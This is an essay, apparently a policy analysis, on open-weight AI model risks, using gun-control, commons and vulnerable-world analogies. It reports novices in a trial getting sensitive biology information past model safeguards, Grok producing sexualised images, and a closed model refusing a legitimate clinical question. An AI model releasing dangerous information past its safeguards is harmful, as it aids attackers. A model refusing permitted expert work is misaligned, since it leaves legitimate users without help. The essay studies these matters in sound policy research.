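The total harm from misuse of open-weight models is unknown. Casper and colleagues, who favour more research on safeguards for these models, say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

Biological weapons are the standard example of a rare misuse with an enormous L. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) reports that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. The best direct evidence on s comes from trials that gave AI to beginners.

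*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

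The models made no clear difference to the main result. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 recorded steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

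The trial also supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But someone planning an attack might practise for more than eight weeks.

The results are very different when the work takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours to solve them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the beginners weren't getting the best answers the models could give. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

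One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better chatbots might not help beginners much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation, based on the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks. The models often gave bad advice. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as passing one planning stage, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

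Hands-on skill may still matter, since the 29 may have been the most able participants. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mistakes they examined no longer appeared in models from 2026. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

The models have improved on written tests. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same test at about 61 per cent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. The laboratory trial gives reason not to treat such scores as a measure of s, but it is more than a year old, so it can't show that s is still low.

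### The poor record of bioterrorists

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes some comfort from history. He points out that the median death toll is zero for the attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism, and that the list leaves out plotters caught before they released anything. Many of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, also don't scale to mass casualties. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody.

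Alexander also argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. At that earlier stage, an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments to panic then and ban everything, long before anyone can wipe out whole towns.

Alexander thinks the best objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attack while AI is only slightly helpful to attackers. The first one could then come when AI is extremely helpful. He agrees this could happen but thinks it unlikely, because AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. Even if attacks don't become more frequent, he expects AI-enabled hacking to alarm governments first.

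The objection is stronger than Alexander allows. A median of zero shows that s has been low, but the expected loss depends on the rare successes, and a median doesn't measure how bad those could be. Unlike anthrax, a disease that spreads between people could turn a small release into a very large disaster. His reply about hacking would help only if governments reacted to hacking by restricting biological abilities too. A ban could stop new models from being released, but existing copies would stay in use. His argument therefore works best if open-weight models improve in small steps, so that the copies in circulation on the day of the ban are still only slightly helpful.

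### Sexual images

Abusive sexual images are a very different harm, because they are already common. Making them takes no laboratory and hardly any skill, so s is close to 1. One image does far less damage than an epidemic, but it can do lasting harm to the person it depicts, who had no say in whether the model was released.

In the autumn of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, studied a single dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged that nearly 3,000 of them broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline, where nobody could detect it. It found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These counts don't include which model made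 each item, so they can't be used to work out what share of the abuse depends on open weights.

Closed models can cause the same harm when their safeguards are poor. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature within weeks. It could not have done so if people had been running copies of the model on their own computers.

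The analogy with gun law fits the misuse of image generators better than it fits biological weapons. The individual harms are limited, numerous and easy to prove, so police can investigate offenders and legislatures can see whether a law is working. The harm from image generators is also a poor reason to restrict models that handle only text, just as handgun murders are a poor reason to restrict air rifles.

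### What are the benefits worth?

The $1,000 benefit in the model was invented, and the real figure is hard to find. Özcan and colleagues say that few studies examine the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they infer a benefit from related fields. A European Commission study estimated that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another study expects open-source software to add about 2.2 per cent to countries' GDP in the long run. These figures make large benefits from open-weight models plausible but don't measure them. The comparison with software is also imperfect, because software that anyone can read and repair is more open than a file of weights.

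Excessive caution also harms legitimate users. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and a molecular biologist scored the best answers, which came from two Chinese open-weight models, at 85 per cent. One question and one judge are too few to rank the models, but the case shows that a safeguard meant for the rare attacker can stop an honest expert, who will then use a model without it.

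The value of a restriction depends on how well it separates harmful uses from useful ones. Most of the benefit of AI comes from ordinary work such as writing and programming, while the largest possible losses come from a few specialised abilities. Banning all open-weight models would therefore sacrifice far more benefit than limiting those abilities. But the line is hard to draw within biology, where the same knowledge can help both a doctor and an attacker.

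### Guns, cars and nuclear weapons

When a law takes away a gun, its owner loses a few uses, such as hunting and self-defence. AI has many more uses, so a better comparison is something people depend on every day, such as the car, which LaFollette contrasted with the gun.

Noah Smith compares AI with cars in Noahpinion. A driver can commit mass murder by driving into a crowd, he writes, but we let the public own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. He thinks keeping AI agents from ordinary people would likewise prevent enormous gains in productivity. Hardly anyone wants to ban cars, though about as many Americans die on the roads each year as from gunshots.

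Cars are the best of the three comparisons for everyday AI. Lawmakers accept that nearly everyone will use cars, so they concentrate on making that use safer, with driving tests, insurance for victims and safety standards for manufacturers. But most road deaths are accidents, and a driving test measures competence and can't detect a driver who means to kill. The harm one driver can do is also limited. In 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, far fewer than an epidemic can kill.

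Gun control is a better model for deliberate misuse of AI. Gun laws are meant to identify dangerous people before they act, but without treating every owner as a suspect. They also account for the fact that the same gun can threaten one person and protect another. Their main weakness as a model for AI is that they developed in response to harms that were small and frequent enough to learn from.

The nuclear comparison is more useful for the largest harms. Smith uses it to argue that no state would leave such power in private hands. A government that believes a technology could kill millions will act before the first attack rather than charge the owner a fee afterward. If AI could do damage on that scale, acting beforehand would be justified even if p and s were very small.

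Smith suspects that we don't regulate AI agents as weapons only because nobody has yet used one to do something horrible. He compares them with airliners, whose destructive power few people appreciated until 11 September 2001. He may be right about the politics, but a general-purpose model that might help an attacker is a much less certain danger than nuclear weapons, which everyone already knew were destructive. A ban on AI would also take far more from ordinary people than the ban on private nuclear bombs, which they have no use for.

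Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are. Households use electricity from reactors without owning a reactor or handling the fuel, much as customers of a closed model get answers without holding the weights. This arrangement makes sense for abilities whose misuse could be catastrophic. But if a government required it for every model, people would lose the independence of running their own, even models too weak to cause a disaster.

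## Is the spread of dual-use technology a tragedy of the commons?

Dual-use technology can be used for good or harm, and its spread can increase the risks even for people who don't use it. The spread is a tragedy of the commons if each person gains by adopting the technology, but the shared harm leaves everyone worse off when all do. Gun ownership fits this pattern fairly well, but ordinary use of AI mostly doesn't. Releasing a powerful open-weight model can go wrong in a different way, because a single developer can make the decision for everyone.

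### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in a 1968 article in the journal Science. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole profit from it, but everyone's herd suffers when the grass runs short, so each herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. None of them has to be wicked or stupid for this to happen. Even if they all see the ruin coming, none of them can prevent it alone.

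Suppose 100 people share a resource, and each can act in a way that gains them 1 but causes damage of 10, split equally among all 100. A person who acts bears only 0.1 of the damage they cause, so acting leaves them 0.9 better off. This is true however many others act, because they bear their share of the others' damage either way. But if all 100 act, each gains 1 and bears damage of 10, ending up 9 worse off than if nobody had acted. Once more than ten people act, even those who act are worse off than if nobody had.

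Damage to others doesn't always produce a tragedy. If the same act gained each person 20, all 100 people could do it and each would still end up 10 ahead. The damage would still be an externality, and a government might want to reduce it, but a complete ban would leave everyone poorer. For cases that do end in ruin, Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and quotas.

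### What would people be using up?

For guns and AI, the shared resource would be public safety, or the security of systems that everyone depends on, such as bank and hospital computers. Hardin applied his argument to pollution as well as grazing, and pollution is the closer comparison because people don't consume safety as cattle consume grass. Each factory adds a little waste to a river that everyone uses, and in the analogy, each person who gets a gun or access to AI adds a little to everyone's risk.

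Cook and Ludwig's estimates for guns fit this description. A household gets the whole benefit of its gun, while the whole county shares the risk. If the gun costs the county $600 a year and there are 100,000 households, the owner's share is less than a cent. Whether this amounts to a tragedy depends on what the gun is worth to its owner. If it is worth $500 a year, universal ownership makes people worse off if each gun costs the county $600 or $1,800 a year, but not if it costs $100. Cook and Ludwig's figures cover that whole range, so gun ownership has the same incentives as Hardin's pasture but may not leave people worse off.

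AI users fit the tragedy of the commons much less well, because honest users add almost nothing to the risk. Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who only want to make a living, a person who tries to start an epidemic intends the harm.

Some petty uses of AI do create a tragedy of the commons, much as overgrazing does, though the gun analogy does not fit them. A job applicant who sends out 500 AI-written applications slightly improves their own chances and takes up a little of many employers' time. If every applicant does this, employers stop reading applications carefully and everyone's chances get worse. The shared resource is employers' attention, and the harm comes from ordinary people with ordinary motives.

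### Arming against the neighbours

People also buy guns because they are afraid of other people's guns. In a 2012 New York Times essay, Jeff McMahan compared private gun ownership to a nuclear arms race. He argued that as more people arm themselves, criminals arm themselves better, the police lose some of their advantage, and anyone without a gun becomes more vulnerable and has more reason to buy one. Once everyone has a gun, he concluded, everyone is less safe than if only the police had them.

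These invented scores show how safe a peaceful person would be, out of 10:

| | Others are unarmed | Others are armed |
|---|---|---|
| **You are unarmed** | 8 | 3 |
| **You are armed** | 7 | 5 |

You are safer with a gun if others have them, but slightly safer without one if they don't, because a gun in the house brings some risk of accidents. Everyone would rather that nobody had guns than that everybody did, but nobody who is surrounded by armed people will disarm first. These people would happily give up their guns if they could be sure that the others would, unlike Hardin's herdsman, who gains by adding a cow even if his neighbours hold back. The same assurance wouldn't persuade a robber to disarm, since he gains most from being the only one armed. In his later post comparing society to a prison, McMahan therefore says the right comparison is with a third party who disarms both the attacker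 and the victim and then protects the victim.

As Huemer objected, some people would still be less safe under a gun ban, but an arms race can leave most people worse off without harming everyone. Crummett and Swenson answered that a government rarely knows who the exceptions will be. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer replies to this kind of defence with a story about a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent person. The sheriff forges evidence against the owner of a certain car without knowing who owns it. As far as the sheriff knows, each villager is then less likely to suffer from the frame-up than from the riot, yet the frame-up still seems wrong. The story shows that ignorance of the victim's identity isn't a complete excuse. But many people think it matters morally that the sheriff's plan works only because an innocent person goes to prison, whereas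 a gun ban can work without anyone being attacked.

Buchanan and Stell make a more practical objection in *McMahan’s Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*. They say that McMahan compares an armed society with a fully disarmed one, although no real ban would disarm everybody. A black market would supply people who ignore the law, organised crime would profit, and law-abiding people would probably end up less safe than lawbreakers. In the table, law-abiding people would move from 5 to 3 instead of to 8. This objection is strong in the United States, where people already own hundreds of millions of guns, and weaker in a country with few.

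Buchanan and Stell also point out that the American homicide rate has halved since 1980 while gun ownership has risen sharply. That counts against the claim that more guns always bring more killing. But much else changed in those years, and Cook and Ludwig's comparison of counties is better evidence about the effect of guns because it accounts for nationwide trends.

The arms-race comparison applies only in part to people who use AI for protection. A company that uses a model to find and repair flaws in its own software threatens nobody, so its defence is more like a lock than a gun. The comparison fits AI companies and governments better. Each may rush to release a model with less testing than it would like because it fears that a rival will release one first.

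### The least careful developer

Economists often assume that a community's supply of a shared good is the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a low island builds a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the supply equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success is enough.

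Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the usual rule of adding up contributions, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who skimps on the wall floods his own fields, so he can't leave the work to his neighbours. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions.

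The economist Hal Varian applies these rules to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his weakest-link model, security depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose several companies each value a secure system at 1, and x units of effort by the least careful company give the system a 1 − e⁻ˣ chance of staying secure. An extra unit of effort is then worth e⁻ˣ, so a company whose effort costs c per unit stops when e⁻ˣ falls to c and the chance of security is 1 − c. If three companies have costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the third stops when the chance of security reaches 60 per cent, and the others gain nothing by doing more. The best result for the three together would be 80 per cent, because their average cost is 0.2. If a fourth company joins with a cost of 0.6, the chance of security drops to 40 per cent.

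Model developers resemble these companies in one respect. The public's protection against a given dangerous ability depends largely on the developer with the poorest safeguards, because an attacker whom nine models refuse can try a tenth. Guns are different because each gun a careless dealer sells arms only one person at a time, and careful dealers still keep some criminals unarmed. A file of weights takes almost no effort to copy, so one careless release can supply everyone.

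Hirshleifer's encouraging result doesn't carry over to developers, because it depends on the careless landowner's own fields flooding. A developer that releases a poorly protected model may gain customers and publicity, while the victims of misuse are mostly strangers. Varian concludes that the law should set a standard of due care and make those who fall below it pay for the damage. In his weakest-link model, making people pay regardless of how careful they were does not generally produce the right amount of effort.

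### One optimist among twenty

A careful, well-meaning developer can still release something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want the common good and can each take a certain step alone. Each member honestly estimates the step's value, but the estimates contain errors. If the step is harmful, the member with the most optimistic estimate may take it anyway, and everyone is affected. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't. Austin thought a few would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

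Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly believing otherwise. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 20 developers who each have a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. It is about 23 per cent with 5 developers and 92 per cent with 50.

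Developers' errors are partly shared, because they read the same research and run similar tests. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 5 per cent, so partly shared errors would put it between 5 and 64 per cent. Commercial pressure raises the risk by giving each developer a reason to believe that its own model is safe. Even so, this account describes the release of weights better than Hardin's does, because the harm comes from a single decision that the developer can't undo instead of from many small ones.

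Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way is to demand a larger expected benefit when more people could take the same step. In one version of their model, a person alone could act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. Another way is to follow a majority vote. If the developers' errors are independent, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 would wrongly vote for release is below one in a billion. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

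A group that always followed the majority would prevent some useful acts of defiance. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failures, and that a vote that included people outside the government might have supported him. The same reasoning suggests that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones voting on a release whose risks fall on the public.

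The unilateralist's curse also applies when one party can block something good. If the officials behind the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models overestimated the danger, one government's mistake deprived everyone of a useful tool. The curse is therefore a reason to share decisions about both releases and bans.

### If anyone could destroy a city

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines an extreme case of the problem, in which physicists in the 1930s found a way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Governments might have banned research in physics, but someone would eventually have rediscovered or leaked the secret. Bostrom thinks many cities would then have been destroyed, even if nearly everyone had behaved well.

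His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

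Some of the dangers Bostrom describes come from ordinary incentives. In one, a great many people each do slight damage for their own benefit, as on Hardin's pasture, and he suspects that saving less than 1 per cent of income could tempt half the world to join in. In another, a few powerful states have good reason to strike first, as in an arms race. An easily made nuclear bomb would be dangerous even without such incentives, because a few people who want destruction for its own sake or don't care what happens to them could use it. If one person in a million is like this, there are more than 8,000 of them. Bostrom thinks halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a small remainder could still be enough to cause the destruction.

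Threats of punishment don't deter such people, so the authorities would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which he considers well known, and he doesn't recommend the system for the world as it is. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a technology could kill billions.

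Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, concludes that worldwide surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand, partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is reassuring if an attack requires a skilled team, since few such teams will form, but much less so if one person could succeed alone. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

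Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises people, and that expanded policing could do so even when governments mean well. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A novel is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible. Ćirković would rather work against totalitarian movements and map which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, so that people can avoid them.

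False alarms would be another difficulty. If the system caught all 8,300 dangerous people among the world's 8.3 billion but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would produce 8.3 million false alarms, a thousand for every real threat. Whoever ran it would also have enormous power over everyone else, which is the danger that Howard and Zuckerberg want to prevent by spreading AI widely.

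Bostrom also suggests a much smaller measure. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, governments could have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service. Keeping the most dangerous biological abilities in closed AI models would be a similar step. It would intrude far less on ordinary life than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, and people could support it without fully accepting Bostrom's hypothesis.

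### Commons that people govern themselves

Hardin's critics reply that many real commons don't end in ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for showing how communities look after common resources. Her book *Governing the Commons* includes local communities that did so without regulation from above, according to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*. One of her cases is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers knew who had grazing rights, could count one another's cows, and fined people who broke the rule.

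The leading AI developers have some of the same advantages as villagers who share a pasture. They are few, know one another and face the same problems repeatedly, so they could agree on tests before release without waiting for a world government. But they can't keep newcomers out the way a village can, because a new developer can appear in any country. The users of a downloaded model are even harder to govern this way, because they are numerous and mostly anonymous, and nobody can count what they do.

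Users of open-weight models have nonetheless built a working commons of their own. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found that members of r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines, share datasets, tests and software, and build on one another's work. Members value reliability, privacy and control, but they also choose open models partly to get around what they see as censorship by AI companies. Törbel's villagers protected the pasture because they depended on it themselves, and a community can likewise look after its shared tools very well while doing little for outsiders whom a model might harm.

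### Open models as a shared good

Supporters of open models can reply that the models themselves are the commons. Unlike the grass on a common pasture, a model doesn't run out, because one person's copy leaves just as much for everyone else. The danger is then that too few models get made. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and is worth $10 to each of 50 million people. A developer that can collect only a tenth of that $500 million in value earns $50 million, so it has no commercial reason to train the model. Restrictions that add to the cost would make such releases even rarer.

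Hirshleifer's best-shot rule strengthens this argument, since many users need only the best open model and each company may wait for another to pay for it. Public models don't seem scarce overall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million on Hugging Face by 2025. But many of these are adaptations of other models, and the supply of powerful new ones depends on a few companies that can change their minds, as Meta did.

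A shortage would hurt some countries more than others. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips. People elsewhere can download a model they could not have trained themselves and adapt it to their own language and laws. If governments remove this option without replacing it, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels or to suppliers that Western regulators can't reach. As partial evidence, Gomes cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is evidence that employees break workplace bans, but it doesn't measure how many people would evade a law against releasing dangerous weights.

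Gomes accepts that the weights that give a country independence also let users remove safeguards. Undersupply is therefore a reason to support open models, but not to release every model. A government could pay developers to build and publish models for medicine, education and less widely spoken languages, and make the money conditional on tests for dangerous abilities. Poorer countries would get models they could run themselves, and no company would have to publish its most dangerous one.

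## Do well-meaning users with AI stop malicious users with AI?

Supporters of wide access usually assume that well-meaning users, who are far more numerous, will stop the malicious ones. Zuckerberg's argument about a balance of power and Knighton's reply to Wroe both depend on this assumption. Knighton's reply cites how often Americans defend themselves with guns. Knighton estimates that this happens between 500,000 and a couple of million times a year, but other estimates are as low as 65,000.

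### Counting defensive gun uses

*Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995) gives the best-known high estimate of defensive gun use in the United States, about 2.5 million uses a year. The estimate comes from an anonymous telephone survey of nearly 5,000 adults. Interviewers asked everyone whether they had used a gun for protection in the past five years, even without firing it, and then whether this had happened in the past year. About 66 people, or 1.33 per cent, said they had done so themselves in the past year. Kleck and Gertz applied that percentage to almost 200 million American adults.

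The low estimates come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews people in about 50,000 households. Interviewers ask people whether they have been the victim of a crime such as assault or burglary, and ask only those who say yes what they did to protect themselves. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) cites this survey's estimates of about 65,000 defensive gun uses a year in the late 1980s and 116,000 in the early 1990s.

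The high and low estimates of defensive gun use differ partly because the surveys ask different questions. A man who shows his gun to a stranger loitering outside his house may call it self-defence, but the official survey doesn't count it if no crime has taken place. In an experiment with 3,006 people, the official survey's questions produced only a third as many reports of defensive gun use as questions that everyone had to answer. The high estimate is 22 times the low one, so the difference in questions still leaves about a sevenfold gap unexplained.

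In *Survey research and self-defense gun use*, the public health researcher David Hemenway blames survey error. He explains that when an event is rare, nearly everyone surveyed could falsely report it, but hardly anyone has a real case to leave out. Suppose 5 of 5,000 people really used a gun in self-defence last year, and all 5 say so. If 61 of the other 4,995 also say yes, because they misremember the date or want to seem brave and prudent, the survey finds 66 cases. The false answers come from only 1.2 per cent of the people who had not used a gun in self-defence, but they raise the national estimate from about 190,000 to 2.5 million.

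Kleck thinks the official survey has the opposite fault. Its interviewers work for the government and know who the respondents are, and he doubts that people will tell them about pointing a deadly weapon at someone. Hemenway answers in The Trace (2022) that he has never heard of a criminal case arising from the survey. People under arrest conceal drug use much more often than they invent it, which gives Kleck's suspicion some support. The National Research Council found no factual basis for deciding which error was larger.

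But for Kleck and Gertz to be right, the official survey must miss about 19 of every 20 defensive uses. It is much easier to believe that about one in 80 of their respondents gave an answer that doesn't belong in the count, which is all the error needed for the official survey to be right. At least 19 other surveys have produced figures like theirs, but this is weak confirmation, since any survey that asks everyone about a rare event is open to the same error. The research organisation RAND called 2.5 million "not plausible", according to The Trace. The true number is probably well below Knighton's range, though it could be well above the official figure.

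In a more recent survey of 3,000 adults with access to a gun, *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (Anestis, Burke and colleagues, 2025) found that 91.7 per cent had never used a gun defensively. People exposed to gun violence, and those who carried guns more often, were more likely to have used one defensively. This could mean that guns protect a minority who live in danger, as Huemer would expect, or that carrying a gun draws people into confrontations.

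Even an accurate count of defensive gun uses would not show whether armed citizens reduce crime. Hemenway says most defensive gun uses happen during arguments, and each person in an argument may think the other is the aggressor. The count would also miss burglars who stay away because they fear an armed owner. Studying what happens to crime when more people carry guns is more useful.

### What happened when more people carried guns

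In 1979 most American states either banned carrying concealed guns or let officials refuse a permit to people who had no special need for one. Most have since passed right-to-carry laws, under which officials must give a permit to nearly anyone who may legally own a gun. Because states passed these laws in different years, researchers can compare states that had passed them with states that hadn't yet.

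Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, used county data from 1977 to 1992 and concluded that right-to-carry laws deter violent crime. They estimated that if the remaining states had adopted such laws in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders and over 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. They also found that some criminals switched to property crimes in which they could avoid the victim. The paper is the best-known statistical support for the idea that good people with guns stop bad ones.

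According to the National Academies' *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates* (2004), a National Research Council committee reviewed the research on right-to-carry laws and found "no credible evidence" that they either increase or decrease violent crime. Studies with similar data and methods had reached opposite conclusions, and small changes in the factors that researchers controlled for could change the result. One committee member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented in part because he thought the laws did reduce murder.

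Later researchers had more years of data and more states to compare. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, studied 33 states that adopted these laws between 1981 and 2007. For each state, they built a "synthetic control", an average of other states weighted to match its crime trend before the law. If a state later had 500 violent crimes per 100,000 people and its synthetic control had 440, the estimated effect of the law would be an increase of about 14 per cent. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was on average 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the controls. The final version, Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019), gives the same figure. They also estimated an increase in murder, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

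One of their examples shows how hard it is to sort gun carriers into good and bad, because the killer and the person who stopped him both had concealed-carry permits. In 2012 a Pennsylvania man grew angry when a bar asked him to leave because he had a gun. He shot two men, killing one, before the other permit holder shot him.

However, permit holders need not cause most of the harm themselves. In *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?*, Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2022) found that in cities of more than 250,000 people, right-to-carry laws raised violent crime by 20 per cent and gun theft by about 50 per cent. People who carry guns often leave them in cars, where thieves can find them. The share of violent crimes that police solved fell by 9 per cent, perhaps because officers had more gun incidents to handle and more reason to be cautious. Theft and weaker policing together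 might explain at least 30 per cent of the rise in violent crime. Robbery also increased, although it is the crime that armed pedestrians should be best placed to deter.

RAND rates the research on each kind of gun law, and it moved right-to-carry laws to its highest level of evidence, which *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (RAND, 2023) calls "supportive". The fifth and last edition of its review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, according to RAND (2026). We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that this edition finds supportive evidence that the laws increase homicides and overall violent crime.

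Parker, in *Guns in Public*, counts 29 states that have dropped the permit requirement altogether since 2013, and *Jumping the Gun* (2026) estimates that such laws raise violent crime by 7 per cent. The evidence is now fairly strong that having more well-meaning people carry guns in public does not, on balance, stop malicious ones. None of this research settles whether a gun kept at home protects its owner.

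Other kinds of private protection do help strangers. Donohue and colleagues cite research on LoJack, a hidden device that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell as LoJack spread, and since thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, drivers without it benefited too. But a tracking device can't be used to steal a car, whereas an AI model that is good at finding security flaws can be used to attack software as well as repair it. The model's effect therefore depends on which of these it makes easier.

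### One repair for everybody

The offence-defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. For guns, it depends on the individual confrontation. A shopkeeper who drives off a robber protects one shop for one evening, and the robber can try the shop next door. Software is different because millions of computers run copies of the same program. If someone reports a flaw to the company that makes the program, the company can write a single repair, called a patch, that fixes the flaw on every computer that installs it.

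Computer security experts therefore have good reasons to publish flaws, usually after giving the company time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) agrees that such disclosure often favours defence, but warns AI researchers against assuming that the same is true of their own publications. The paper argues that the balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway, in which case secrecy achieves little.

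Releasing a model differs from reporting a flaw in both respects. Someone who reports a flaw tells the defender exactly what to repair, whereas a model comes with no list of the attacks it makes possible, and software updates cannot prevent some of them, such as a phone scam that uses a cloned voice. Few attackers could train a powerful model themselves, so withholding one can delay them more than withholding news of a flaw that they might soon find on their own.

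Patches also reach computers late and unevenly. In this invented example, a company releases a patch, and in each period half of the computers that still need it install it. The table shows the share still vulnerable when attacks begin, given the length of the defenders' head start.

| Head start before attacks | Half install it each week | Half install it each month | Half install it every six months |
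|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 91% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 5% | 50% | 89% |
| 180 days | Almost none | 2% | 50% |

A long head start helps people who update quickly much more than those who don't. If a million computers run the program, a 30-day head start leaves about 50,000 vulnerable with weekly updating but 890,000 with the slowest updating. Some computers never get the patch because the manufacturer has closed or nobody remembers the machine exists.

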